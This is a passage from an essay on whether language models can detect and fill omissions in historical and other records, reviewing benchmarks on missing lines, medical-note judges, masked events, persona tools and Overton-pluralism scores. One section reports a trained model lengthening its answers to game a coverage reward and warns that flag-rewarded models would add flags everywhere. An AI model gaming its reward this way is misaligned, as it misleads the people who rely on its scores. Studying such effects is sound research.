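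Making models larger has not yet solved the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that the ability to make two such steps without writing them out was only beginning to emerge in its largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. With 500 tokens of background text, even these models lost most of their advantage over guessing.

These failures all occur when a model answers without first writing out its reasoning. A model that reasons in writing, as many current assistants do, can first name the friend and then recall the birth date. It could also combine an overseer's habit with a death rate to estimate the missing births on a plantation, but it would first have to consider that births might be missing. The argument therefore fails in principle for omissions that left traces, even if those traces have not yet been put together. In practice,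 a model's chance of recognizing such an omission depends on how many traces there are, how consistently they point to one thing, and whether anything prompts the model to combine them.

### Omissions with neither a description nor a trace

The argument does hold for omissions that nobody has described and that left no trace. Examples are hard to give because describing an omission removes it from this category. The closest is the pair of towns whose surviving letters were identical because complaints were missing not at random from one town's archive, so that no reader, however capable, could tell the two archives apart.

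The argument shows only that a model cannot identify a particular omission of this kind or determine its size, which is narrower than the critics' claim. A model can still know that such omissions exist, much as zoologists know that there are undiscovered species of beetle. The argument also does not show that a model must treat the record as complete. A model could correctly answer that servants in both towns may have complained more than the letters show.

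### Whether historians are better placed

Spivak wrote about human intellectuals, so any proof that nobody can recognize a silence without knowing its content would apply to historians too. Historians, like models, get most of their concepts from other people's words. A historian with only the letters from the two towns would face the same limit as the model.

But historians can look beyond the letters by visiting a record office, excavating a kitchen or interviewing a descendant. Polay and colleagues credit both oral traditions and documents with the recovery of Indigenous histories. Fricker similarly argues that the more actively a hearer listens in conversation, the more the speaker can add to the concepts they share. She doesn't expect listening to cure hermeneutical injustice, because unequal power causes it and it persists even when everyone makes an honest effort. Listening also requires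 a living speaker. A user can tell a model something new, but that doesn't change the model the next user gets.

Historians also know things that people rarely write down, such as how tired a person is after carrying coal upstairs all morning. This knowledge can lead them to ask questions they wouldn't have thought of from the documents alone. It can also mislead them, since a modern historian's idea of a bad employer may differ from that of a housemaid in 1750. Spivak asks historians to suspend "the clamor" of their own consciousness as far as they can.

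Spivak's last example is a death that people close to it misread. In 1926 Bhuvaneswari Bhaduri, who was 16 or 17, hanged herself in her father's flat in Calcutta. She knew that people would blame an illicit affair, so she waited until she was menstruating, which ruled out a pregnancy. Nearly ten years later it came out that she had belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence, which had entrusted her with an assassination she could not face. Spivak learned of this through family connections, so no training corpus would have contained the story before she published it.

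Spivak then asked another Bengali scholar to look into the case. The scholar wondered why anyone would be interested in Bhaduri when her sisters had led such full lives, and reported that the nieces attributed her suicide to illicit love. In *Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, Spivak writes that this failure of communication unnerved her so much that she declared that the subaltern cannot speak, which she now calls "an inadvisable remark". She adds that Bhaduri, a middle-class woman, was not a "true" subaltern. Bhaduri had deliberately left evidence to rule out illicit love, and her real reason had been known for decades, but her nieces still gave that explanation.

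## Finding and filling gaps in documents

If a book of parish minutes jumps from page 12 to page 15, a leaf is missing. The page numbers reveal the gap but not what the leaf said. Someone who knew the parish well might be able to guess, but only after noticing the gap. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede et al., 2025) calls gaps that somebody has already located "known unknowns" and the others "unknown unknowns". A model could be good at filling known gaps and still fail to notice unknown ones.

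Researchers can test finding and filling gaps more easily with documents than with a training corpus, because they can remove part of a complete document and keep that part as the answer. The document goes into the prompt, so the test depends less on what the model learned in training, though that knowledge can still suggest what the document should contain.

### Comparing a cut text with its original

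*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. For the poems, the prompt described the copy as a student's recitation and asked which lines the student had missed.

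The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that copied out the whole original would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 18%.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. Additions were much easier to spot than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of cutting lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

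They suspect the cause is attention, the operation by which most current language models draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with a key that belongs to each earlier token. The better the match, the more that earlier token influences the result. A query can match the keys of an inserted line about a boy wizard, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy and therefore no keys to match.

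To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker, such as the words "missing line", wherever they had made a cut. Scores rose by a relative 35.7%, averaged over three models and two kinds of marker. With the better marker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%.

The attention account predicts this improvement, but so do simpler explanations. Markers show how many cuts there are and where, so the model only has to find the same place in the original and copy the line. People would presumably do better with markers too. The deleted line also still has keys in the original, so a model could look for each original line in the copy. Models that reason in writing may do something like this, but in 2025 reasoning raised the scores of two models by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens per answer.

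A newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did much better on two of the three kinds of document. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with it in *Croissant Tasks* to see whether an AI agent could reproduce published experiments. The agent wrote the program that ran the test, but Claude 4 Sonnet compared the texts itself, once with the original paper's prompts and once with prompts derived from a structured description of the task.

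| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% | 81.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, derived prompts | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% | 74.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet presumably still uses attention, so its scores on poems and numbers suggest that better training can overcome most of the difficulty. The code scores are harder to interpret because changing the prompt nearly halved them. They probably depend on how the model understood the instructions as well as on what it noticed. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

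Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve their whole test, so an assistant that can run programs doesn't need to find the cuts by reading. A historian who has both a governor's draft and the letter he sent can therefore get a reliable list of what the governor took out. But most archival documents have no surviving fuller version, and Fu and colleagues warn that solving their test would not show that a model can handle omissions in general.

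### Checking a summary against its source

Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. A second model, called a judge, may then check the note against the complete transcript. The note is a summary and should leave out most of the conversation, so the judge has to identify which omissions matter.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on 495 pairs of notes. Each pair had one complete note and one with a single flaw, which was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would get 50%. Across eight designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

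In a clinic, the judge would see only one note. When tested that way, the strongest of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission, barely more than the 6.5% of complete notes it flagged.

Fox and colleagues think that asking "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, so they had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was present in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt describing the same procedure flagged more of both, at 36.9% and 6.2%.

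Both versions still miss most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the first version would flag about 25 of those 100. It would also flag about 24 of the 900 complete notes, so about half of its warnings would be false.

The list may also help less than the comparison suggests. The eight ordinary designs ran with reasoning switched off, while the long prompt ran with it on. Fox and colleagues also gave one of the ordinary prompts to a Gemini model whose reasoning they could not switch off. Without making a list, it flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes and less than 4% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues run judges of this kind commercially, so an independent test would be useful.

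People may not have the same trouble noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

The test was difficult to build. The researchers tried to remove 126 facts from notes completely and failed 55 times, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in the notes appeared more than once. Such repetition helps historians who read against the grain, but it caused the judges to fail. Neither version of the method worked when a note had lost its main statement of a fact but kept a passing mention elsewhere. A check for whether a family history mentions its servants could fail in the same way, since a single line about a maid's wages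 would pass it.

Adapting the method to archives requires a substitute for the transcript. To check household papers for missing people, a historian or a model needs a list of who lived in the household, perhaps from a tax return or a parish register. Without such a record, the list has to come from general knowledge of similar households, and it will have the same gaps as that knowledge.

### Finding omissions without an original

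General knowledge can also make a gap harder to see. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on 452 pictures that each had an essential part removed, asking whether that part was visible. Human annotators correctly said no 97.6% of the time. The models did so between 39.6% and 70.1% of the time, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scoring 54.2%. On the unedited pictures, all nine were right at least 94% of the time.

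When the models were wrong, each described the missing part as clearly visible more often than as hard to see. They probably answered from what such things normally look like. They made these errors even though the question named the part. A model reading an account book with no kitchen wages in it would have to identify what was missing without that help.

Several news outlets usually cover the same event, so other reports can substitute for a missing original. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, used this overlap to look for articles that mislead by leaving things out. In one example, a report on a protest omitted its background and causes, which made the conflict between protesters and police look worse.

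The OmiGraph system first gathers articles published in the days (typically three) before the article being checked, and keeps those closest to it in topic. It splits all the articles into short segments. A language model compares the article's segments with those of the related articles, judges whether the article has left something out, and suggests a reason, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". Finally, a neural network uses the text, the apparent omissions and the suggested reasons to classify the article as misinformation or not. Adding OmiGraph to existing misinformation detectors raised their F1 scores by 5.4% on average across an English and a Chinese collection.

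That figure measures whether the system labelled articles correctly, so it is only indirect evidence that the omissions it found were real or important. The suggested reasons for the omissions have even less support, because a reporter could write the same article whether they left out the background to a protest to mislead readers or to fit a 300-word limit.

Historians compare accounts in a similar way. A few writers gave Colonel Sans Souci's rank and origin, which let Trouillot notice that most others had left them out. The method fails when every account leaves out the same thing. If no newspaper in Detroit reported that the police kept stopping Black drivers, comparing the newspapers would not reveal the omission. The neighbouring articles OmiGraph uses also predate the one it is checking, so it has little to compare with the first report of a story.

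### Critical fabulation

Someone who finds a gap still has to decide whether to fill it. Saidiya Hartman proposed critical fabulation as an answer in her 2008 essay "Venus in Two Acts". Venus was a girl who died on a slave ship, and the little we know about her comes from the captain's murder trial. Hartman considered writing a scene in which Venus and another girl who died on the voyage were friends. She decided against it, partly because the scene would have served to console Hartman herself.

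Sui and colleagues describe fairly strict rules for the practice. The writer starts from a close reading of the surviving records and stays within what their context supports. The writer then takes the point of view of people marginalized in the archive and imagines what might have happened to them, but must not present speculation as fact or invent new historical realities. Hartman's own aims include "describing as fully as possible the conditions that determine the appearance of Venus". Many of those conditions can be documented from the plentiful records of ships, cargoes and courts, even where the girls themselves left no records.

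The argument for writing this way is that the usual standard of evidence favours people with plenty of records. If historians tell only the stories they can document well, each new history will leave out the same people the archive did. Sui and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its data as if they were general truths.

One objection to such a story is that nobody can check it. Historians already risk reading what they hope to find into gaps in the record, and a novelist's freedom makes that easier. Hartman partly answers this by being open about her method, so her readers know that they are not reading testimony. It also helps a little that she decided against writing the scene about the two girls. The scene was plausible and moving, and no document contradicted it, but she didn't think that was reason enough to write it.

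### Guessing a masked event

Sui and colleagues asked whether language models could help with this work, which takes a lot of close reading. They call their version critical confabulation because it deliberately uses models' tendency to confabulate.

The researchers used the Black Writing and Thought Collection, an archive of 20,686 documents dating from the early 1700s to modern times. Much of it had appeared in print, but a sizeable part had never circulated widely. To avoid testing memorization, they searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of models from Ai2, and excluded documents whose sentences appeared there often. They then looked for people who appeared in at least three of the remaining documents but fewer than 100 times in OLMo 2's training data. Removing trivial mentions by hand left 156 people.

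OpenAI's o3 model turned the documents about each person into a dated timeline, usually of four to nine one-sentence events. The researchers hid one event at a time and asked 19 models to supply it from the rest. The prompt marked where the gap was and gave the dates the event fell between. In half the runs, it also gave the type of event.

A program scored each guess by converting it and the real event into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their storylines, and measuring how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. Identical sentences score 100, and guesses that scored at least 73.13 counted as correct. The researchers chose that threshold because it best matched the judgement of one annotator, an undergraduate history student, who had labelled guesses as similar or different. The match was good but imperfect, with an F1 of 0.805 averaged over the two labels, and they measured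 it on the same examples they had used to choose the threshold.

A guess can therefore pass this test and still be historically false. Suppose that a teacher became secretary of a teachers' association in 1917, and a model guessed that she became treasurer of a church society. The guess might pass because both describe a woman taking an office in a local organization. It would be a reasonable suggestion about the sort of life she led, but a biographer who printed it would be making a mistake.

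GPT-5 had the best score, 59.7%, when given the type of event. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.8% with one unusual prompt, which is some evidence that models can do this without having memorized the people. But the same model scored 38.5% with the basic prompt, and the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 48.4% to 34.3% with the unusual one. Because scores vary so much with the prompt, it is hard to say how much any single score reflects an understanding of the person's life.

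Models found some types of event much easier than others:

| Type of event | Share of guesses counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Roles, such as a job or office | 44.8% |
| Relations with other people | 41.4% |
| Actions | 37.8% |
| Observations | 36.2% |
| Thoughts and opinions | 24.9% |

Sui and colleagues suggest that opinions are hard to infer because neighbouring events give few clues to them. A woman who taught in 1915 and ran the school in 1920 was probably teaching in between, but those dates are little help in working out what she thought of the school board. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to recover what London housemaids thought of their employers, since their opinions are what is missing. Using several models would not help much either. For 59.1% of the events, at least ten of the 19 models failed, so they tended to fail on the same ones.

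The test is also easier than working with a real archive because Sui and colleagues told the models where the gap was. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model would have noticed it, and they leave detection to later work. Detection matters because some of the timelines had other gaps that nobody had marked. Specialists checked 30 timelines and found that only two thirds included the most significant events in the person's life. The models guessed at the hidden event as if the rest of the list were complete.

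The second difference is that somebody had recorded every hidden event. Real gaps contain events that nobody wrote down or kept, and these are likely to be different kinds of events. A model might be quite good at guessing which post a teacher held but useless at guessing that the teacher had quarreled with the school board, if the board left the quarrel out of its minutes. Because such events are not missing at random, success on recorded events cannot establish how well a model would do on unrecorded ones.

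### Conjecture that enters the record

A model's guess can be useful even when it is wrong. If a model guesses that a woman held office in a teachers' association, a historian can look for the association's papers. Sui and colleagues want models to offer several possibilities rather than a single version, which would give the historian more places to look. Once the historian has checked a guess, it does not need to be published.

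Filling gaps is dangerous when readers can't tell the guesses from the evidence. Finn and Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* examines chatbots that answer questions from an archive's digitized documents. The European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg already offer such chatbots to the public. Search software picks out documents that seem relevant, and a language model uses them to write an answer with references.

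According to a 2024 article that Finn and Khosrowi cite, the Parliament's chatbot used at most ten documents per answer, chosen from 75,000 checked files, or 5% of the 1.5 million in the archive. Yet the archive's website announced that its holdings "now speak directly to citizens", and a commenter on LinkedIn praised the history the chatbot gave as "not filtered". Finn and Khosrowi worry that a fluent summary gives an illusion of completeness. It joins up to ten documents into a continuous account, and the reader can't see what is missing between them. Archives also often digitize the well-documented first, which adds to the problem.

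They suggest that archives call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, and prominently state the number and kind of documents it draws on. They also give existing tools some credit for warning users about errors and sometimes pointing out bias in the documents. Their evidence comes from the archives' publicity and public comments. A study of what users conclude from these answers would show how serious the problem is and whether changing the label helps.

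In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) take a much more favourable view of invented text. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on texts from 1800 to 1875 and treat its errors as clues to how Victorians thought. When they asked it about a computer, it described a diseased lung, "enlarged and hypertrophied". They attribute this to a chain of associations from computing to statistics, then to the medical statistics of the period, and then to lungs.

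The chain is ingenious, but a small model trained on more than 10,000 medical texts might easily describe a lung for no particular reason. In 1875, "computer" was an ordinary word for a person who did calculations, so a Victorian would have found the question less puzzling than the model's answer suggests. To support their reading, Grigorian and Yaghoobian would need to show that the model mentions lungs more often when prompted with "computer" than with unrelated words. They do caution that the outputs extrapolate from the writing of the time and should not be taken for the views of individual people. They also note that the corpus underrepresents working-class and colonized people.

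Another of their experiments shows that such text can be mistaken for a source. Two English scholars read 20 paragraphs, half of them Victorian and half generated by the model. One scholar identified all the generated paragraphs, while the other thought four of the ten were real. The second scholar judged one of those four, about life in a country parish, "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian." It quoted a treatise on agriculture by a "Dr. D'Arblay" and a remark by a member of Parliament.

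The scholars also mistook real paragraphs for machine writing, in nine of their 20 verdicts on them. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought the phrase "brick-and-mortar" dated from the 1990s. With only two readers and 20 paragraphs, the percentages mean little. But the errors went in both directions, so invented text might do harm even when it fools nobody, by giving readers a reason to doubt real documents that seem odd.

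The usual remedy is to label invented text, which works as long as the label stays attached. Sand's article makes clear which phrases of Setsuko S.'s diary Gemini invented, but that distinction may be lost when a training corpus is prepared. Sui and colleagues list provenance tracking among the safeguards they still have to build. A notice at the top of a page is the easiest kind of label to lose, so it is safer to express the doubt in the sentence itself, as Hartman does when she writes about what might have happened. "She may have joined the association in 1917" is still a conjecture when copied, although a model that summarizes the page could drop the "may have".

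## Getting models to name missing perspectives

A model can be useful by telling the reader whose perspective is missing, without guessing what it was. Most assistants will do something like this when asked, but some perspectives are missing from nearly every historical account, so a model can name a missing one correctly by accident.

A useful note about a missing perspective specifies whose view is absent, why the record lacks it, and what in the answer might change if it were included. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) asks models for "scoping", which means marking the limits and partiality of any view they express. That is a good start, but a stock caveat that fits almost any answer could arguably satisfy it.

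### A flag for an answer about Captain Cook

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. It answered that the islanders welcomed Cook at first, that tensions grew, and that the visit "ended tragically with his death". Zhao and colleagues point out that the answer omitted Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi, and the venereal diseases and tuberculosis that his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

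A stock caveat on this answer might read:

> This account may not reflect all perspectives, especially those of Indigenous people.

This is true, but it would be equally true of an answer about Columbus, and it doesn't tell the reader which sentence to doubt. A useful flag might read:

> Most of this account goes back to the journals of Cook and his officers. Hawaiian had no written form in 1779, so the islanders who met them wrote nothing at the time. Hawaiian writers began recording their elders' memories in the 1830s. "Welcomed" and "tensions grew" describe what the British noticed without explaining why Hawaiians acted as they did, and the elders' memories could change both descriptions.

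A historian can check any of those sentences and might find it wrong. That is an advantage over the stock caveat, which nobody can refute.

Neither note fixes the answer, though. British officers recorded the attempt to seize the chief, and Cook wrote in his journal about the danger of infecting the islanders. ChatGPT's answer left out these facts even though they are in the record, so the right response is to add them. A note regretting lost Hawaiian voices would wrongly attribute the omission to gaps in the archive.

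The following prompt adapts the questions that historians ask of a document:

> Answer the question, then check your answer.
>
> 1. Who took part in these events or lived with the results?
> 2. Who made the sources behind each main claim, and why?
> 3. Which people from step 1 did the makers of those sources have no reason, or no wish, to record?
> 4. Did those people leave accounts elsewhere, leave none, or leave some that are now lost? If you don't know, say so.
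> 5. Which words or claims in your answer would their accounts most likely change, and what source could test this?
>
> If you have left out a fact that is on record, add it. If a missing view could change the answer, say how in three sentences or fewer. Otherwise add nothing.

The list of people comes first because it is easier to find what is missing when there is something to check against, as it was in Fox and colleagues' medical notes. The last instruction is there because a model told to find a missing perspective will nearly always produce one.

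This prompt is an untested illustration, but it would be simple to test. Researchers could collect the model's flags for a hundred answers, shuffle them, and ask readers to match each flag to its answer. If readers did no better than chance, the flags would be generic caveats. The test should include some questions that need no flag, such as the boiling point of water.

### Prompting for people who are not in the room

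Therapists and businesses sometimes use an empty chair to represent someone who is absent. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe trying a software version at a three-day student assembly on how a university should reduce its carbon emissions. The 19 delegates were undergraduates who already cared about the subject, so the assembly had no staff or faculty and probably few people indifferent to emissions.

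The student delegates used the tool for one hour, in four small groups. It transcribed the first half hour of their discussion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then invented three people with a stake in the outcome. When a group chose one, the model wrote in that person's voice about what the students had got wrong or left out. Several of the invented people owned small businesses nearby and worried about costs.

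Delegates gave the tool an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7, for prompting discussion of missing perspectives. They gave 5.42 to the questions it proposed for a panel of experts, and some found those questions too general. They did not adopt most of them, but two groups recommended questions about small businesses that closely resembled the tool's.

The prompt helped the model considerably in deciding who was missing. It identified the speakers as undergraduates, suggested university employees and local residents as candidates, and required at least one person with little interest in sustainability. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the students would have thought of small-business owners themselves if asked who was missing. And although no small-business owners were in the room, GPT-4o's training corpus must contain many of their complaints. The study shows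 that a model can bring up people missing from a conversation, but it is weak evidence that a model can do the same for people missing from its corpus.

Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners whether the personas sounded like them, and a later study gives reason to doubt that they would have said yes. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with people in studies involving 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. When the models answered as members of a group, they tended to misrepresent its views and to make its members sound more alike than they are. One likely reason is that text is seldom labelled with its writer's identity. Much of what a model associates with blind people may therefore be what sighted people wrote about them, just as most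 writing about London's housemaids came from employers.

Models can also flatten a group by praising it. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how models portray disabled people, warns that purely flattering portraits erase individuality and hide hardship.

The case for personas is that they make an abstract concern vivid. One delegate said that a persona's background made it seem like "a real person that has a real problem". But the model had made up that background, so the detail that persuaded the delegate was not evidence. Another delegate feared that the tool would become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and wanted it to raise missing points without presenting them as people. A flag does roughly this, and it can't oversimplify housemaids' opinions if it doesn't say what they are.

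Adding more simulated people doesn't seem to restore the missing range of views. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents rated statements and ranked policies before and after each discussion, and Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between their answers. Groups of agents started with about a third of the diversity of human groups. Human groups usually move closer together as they talk, but the agents moved further apart. In a pilot, giving the agents personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

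In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) looked at written opinions instead. They grouped sentences from Goodreads book reviews by meaning, then checked which groups appeared in model-written reviews. With some prompts, some models came close to covering the full range, but the rarer points still appeared less often than in the human reviews. Book reviews are a favourable case because people post so many of them publicly.

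The wording of a question may also affect whose views appear in the answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. Asking why the Hawaiians turned on Cook already takes a side, so it might get a narrower answer than a neutral question would.

*Same question, different history* (2026) tested 11 models in 12 languages on 21 disputes over credit for an invention. The models usually acknowledged the dispute, but they were more likely to leave out rivals when one English-speaking claimant dominated. Less prominent claimants from elsewhere did better when the question was in their own language. Repeating a question in the language of the people who may be missing is therefore an easy check, although it would not reveal the absence of housemaids who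 spoke the same language as their employers.

### Overton pluralism

Some researchers would rather have a model cover every reasonable view in a single answer than speak for one absent person. They call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political term for the range of opinions considered acceptable at a given time. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues defined a view as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, even if inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.

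Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score. An answer's coverage is the fraction of the views in the window that it represents. On gun control, for example, they found six views. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with one mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. If each view counted in proportion to its supporters, the same answer would score about 0.66.

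The views came from a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own. People who voted alike counted as holding the same view. An answer covered a view if the people who held it gave that answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

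The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. The score rose only to 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight represented it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate the ratings for three newer models on the 15 most political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, while the original eight ranged from 0.22 to 0.36. All of these models are now at least a year old.

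A neutral answer is not necessarily pluralistic, because it can avoid offending anyone by representing no particular view. In this study, models that covered more views tended to strike people as more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but the comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance.

Training can make a model's answers cover considerably more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a small model by having it write several answers to each question. Software compares the views in each answer with a reference list, pairing each view with at most one entry. The answer is rewarded mainly for the share of the list it matches, and also for containing views that differ from one another. Training then makes the model more likely to give the answers that scored above the average for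 that question.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for several views | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 39.2 | – |

The scores, out of 100, measure how strongly an answer implies the views on the reference list. The trained models had practised on similar lists, with views phrased in a set pattern, which probably explains part of their lead over GPT-5.4. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 and the trained Qwen3 model scored 0.43. Before training, Qwen3 scored 0.34 there with a prompt asking for several views, so training did help with unfamiliar questions.

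When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinct views, the model's answers kept getting longer, which raised the chance of matching something on the list. Anyone who trains a model to flag missing perspectives should expect the same problem, because a model rewarded for the number of flags will learn to add them everywhere.

### Which views the scores reward

A coverage score is only as good as the list of views used to compute it. Fu and colleagues call their lists human perspectives, but according to their ethics statement, an OpenAI model wrote the original entries from what it had learned in pretraining, and people then checked them. Training on such a list mainly teaches one model to mention views that another model could already produce.

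Other lists have different limits. Mundada and colleagues took their list from about 1,200 discussions on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. They agreed with a reviewer that their results are specific to Reddit. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) includes a check called "Missing Perspectives Review", which an answer can pass by presenting two mainstream viewpoints.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' list is the best of these for finding views that a corpus lacks, because living people wrote down their opinions for it, and some of those opinions may have been rare online. But all the participants were English speakers in the United States, and this method can't collect the views of people from the past, such as a housemaid in 1750. The definition of a reasonable view is another obstacle because it requires evidence or wide agreement, and nobody can show either for a view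 that was never recorded.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training cannot recover options nobody elicited. They surveyed work up to October 2026 and found only four papers that tested Overton pluralism against human views in the way they required, none of them for a particular country or social group.

Wu and Bodhwani also recommend measuring validity, the share of a model's views that appear on the list, so that a model can't score well by inventing opinions. This is sensible for opinion polls, but it could penalize a good historical answer. Suppose a reference list drawn from employers' letters contains four views of domestic service. An answer that gives all four scores 4/4 on both coverage and validity. If a better answer also says that servants probably saw things differently, and the scorer counts this as a fifth view, its coverage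 stays at 4/4 but its validity drops to 4/5. Flags for missing perspectives need a separate test against evidence of who was there, such as a parish register, rather than a list of recorded opinions.

### Length and false balance

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that an answer should include only significant positions, because representing every possible one would make it far too long. This is reasonable, but a model may judge a position's significance by how much text supports it, which would always exclude positions that nobody recorded. For a historical question, a better way to judge significance would be to consider who took part and who lived with the consequences.

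A more serious objection is that listing perspectives can create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines this as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. False balance often comes from a sincere wish to be fair. For instance, an answer about the Haitian Revolution could give La Barre's belief that the enslaved did not want freedom the same weight as the fact that they fought for it.

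A flag is less prone to this problem, because saying that a group's testimony is missing doesn't imply that the group was right or that the recorded account is wrong. But a vague flag can still cast doubt on well-supported facts. The stock caveat about Cook applies to the whole answer, including the date of his death. The longer flag applies only to the description of the islanders' behaviour, so it gives readers no reason to doubt that he died in 1779.

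### Explanations that may be invented

A model can name a consideration that didn't affect its answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical cases in which values such as a patient's autonomy and safety conflicted. The models' written reasoning discussed most of the values on both sides (average coverage was 0.86), yet their recommendations remained highly consistent. A good doctor might also weigh both sides and keep reaching the same decision, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But it means a model's statement about what might change its answer needs testing. Researchers could give the model the missing account, ask the question again, and see whether the words it flagged are the ones that change.

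A model's explanation of why it omitted something is even less trustworthy. For example, nothing in Waddington's conversation about forestry could confirm that the model had defaulted to a Western framework. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models asked to justify yes-or-no answers on matters of opinion tended to select supporting arguments and disregard opposing ones. A model's explanation of an omission could also be a justification after the fact.

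For this reason, the reason a flag gives should be about the record rather than the model. A reader can look up whether Hawaiian had a written form in 1779, but not what a model defaulted to. Models can also invent facts about archives, so the reader should treat the stated reason as a lead to check.

### Pointing to sources and people

When people missing from the training record did leave accounts, a model can direct readers to those accounts instead of imitating them. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public-school educators on Oʻahu. The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether the answer reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problems. They also wanted to trace a source's genealogy, an important practice in Hawaiian culture that resembles the archivists' concern with provenance.

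*Mod-Guide* (2026) is a working system that helps people in Bangladesh recognize speech that is insensitive to religious and ethnic minorities. Before GPT-4 writes its feedback, the system retrieves explanations sourced from those communities, so the feedback doesn't depend only on what the model learned in training. Collecting such explanations on a larger scale remains difficult.

For the question about Cook, a model could point to *Ka Mooolelo Hawaii*, a history that students at the Lahainaluna mission school compiled from their elders' memories and published in 1838. Pointing to a source adds nothing invented to the record, unlike the events that Sui and colleagues had models guess. But the book gives only indirect access to the Hawaiians of 1779. Its editor was a missionary, and missionaries condemned Cook for letting the islanders treat him as a god, so the book needs the same scrutiny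 as Cook's journals.

Pointing to people can work better than pointing to documents, because people can object to the way a question is framed. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) proposes auditing AI systems by asking, among other things, which kinds of knowledge count as evidence and whether the people affected can contest the system's categories. Nobody has yet validated this audit. Zhao and colleagues add that auditors without the relevant cultural knowledge often miss such problems, which is a reason to involve the community. They also note that teachers have little time for the work.

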